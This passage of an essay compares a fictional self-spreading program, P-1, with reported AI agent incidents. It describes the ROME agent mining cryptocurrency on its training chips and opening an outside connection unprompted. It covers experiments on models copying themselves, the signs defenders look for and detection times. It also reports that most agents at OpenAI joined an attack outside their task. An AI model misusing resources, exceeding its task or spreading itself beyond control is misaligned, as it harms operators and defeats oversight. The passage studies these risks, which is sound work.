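A smaller incident looks more like P-1's interest in the banks. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an open-source agent that writes and runs code, used the chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access. Early one morning, a firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the alerts kept coming back, and their times matched sessions in which the agent was running commands.

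The developers say that the agent wasn't prompted to take either action and didn't need to for its tasks. They call these actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. "Side effects" fits their evidence better than "instrumental" does. Money from mining could help a model rent computers, but they report no planned purchase and no goal that the mining served. The agent had even diverted computing power from its own training. In their account of the incident, the developers don't mention any attempt to copy the weights.

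If a person had done the same thing, the motive would seem obvious, but ROME might have been following a plan or repeating something it had learned from text about servers. To tell which, the developers would need to know what it did with the proceeds, or whether it stopped mining when it had no use for money.

### How such a model differs from P-1

A present model can't run on spare storage, as P-1 does, because it needs a large block of memory on the right chips. It also uses those chips heavily when it is working, which makes it much easier to notice. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual chip use and new server programs as signs a defender could look for, but note that all of these are routine at a company that works with AI. They cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. At 54 minutes per copy, the rate in the four-country experiment, that would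 allow more than 250 rounds of copying if there were enough suitable machines to copy to.

P-1 also learns as it spreads, but a model's weights normally stay the same while it works. An agent records what it discovers in notes, which it has to pass on separately from the weights, as the agents at OpenAI did. *Self-Replicating Language Models* concludes from this that copying a file exactly gives replication without evolution. To get differences between generations, the researchers had each model write the code and training material for its offspring. They began with models of 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, the largest about a hundred-thousandth the size of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

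A model that copied itself exactly would avoid one of P-1's problems, because its goals couldn't drift through careless rewriting. But it also couldn't improve its weights without much more computing power. So far, coping with unfamiliar computers hasn't required such improvement. Qwen3.6-27B dealt with three different flaws on three machines without retraining, because it had already learned about such flaws.

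The largest difference may be how much each system knows before it acts. P-1 starts with only a method of breaking into computers, and it takes over thousands of them before it reads a newspaper. Before a present model runs its first command, it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including manuals, reports of old break-ins and a good deal about right and wrong.

The agents at OpenAI could apply that last part. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some refused to join. One vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering, tricking a person into giving access. But 533 agents had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them soon took part. One that knew it was going beyond its task explained why it carried on: "However task impossible,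 peers doing it. We should continue."
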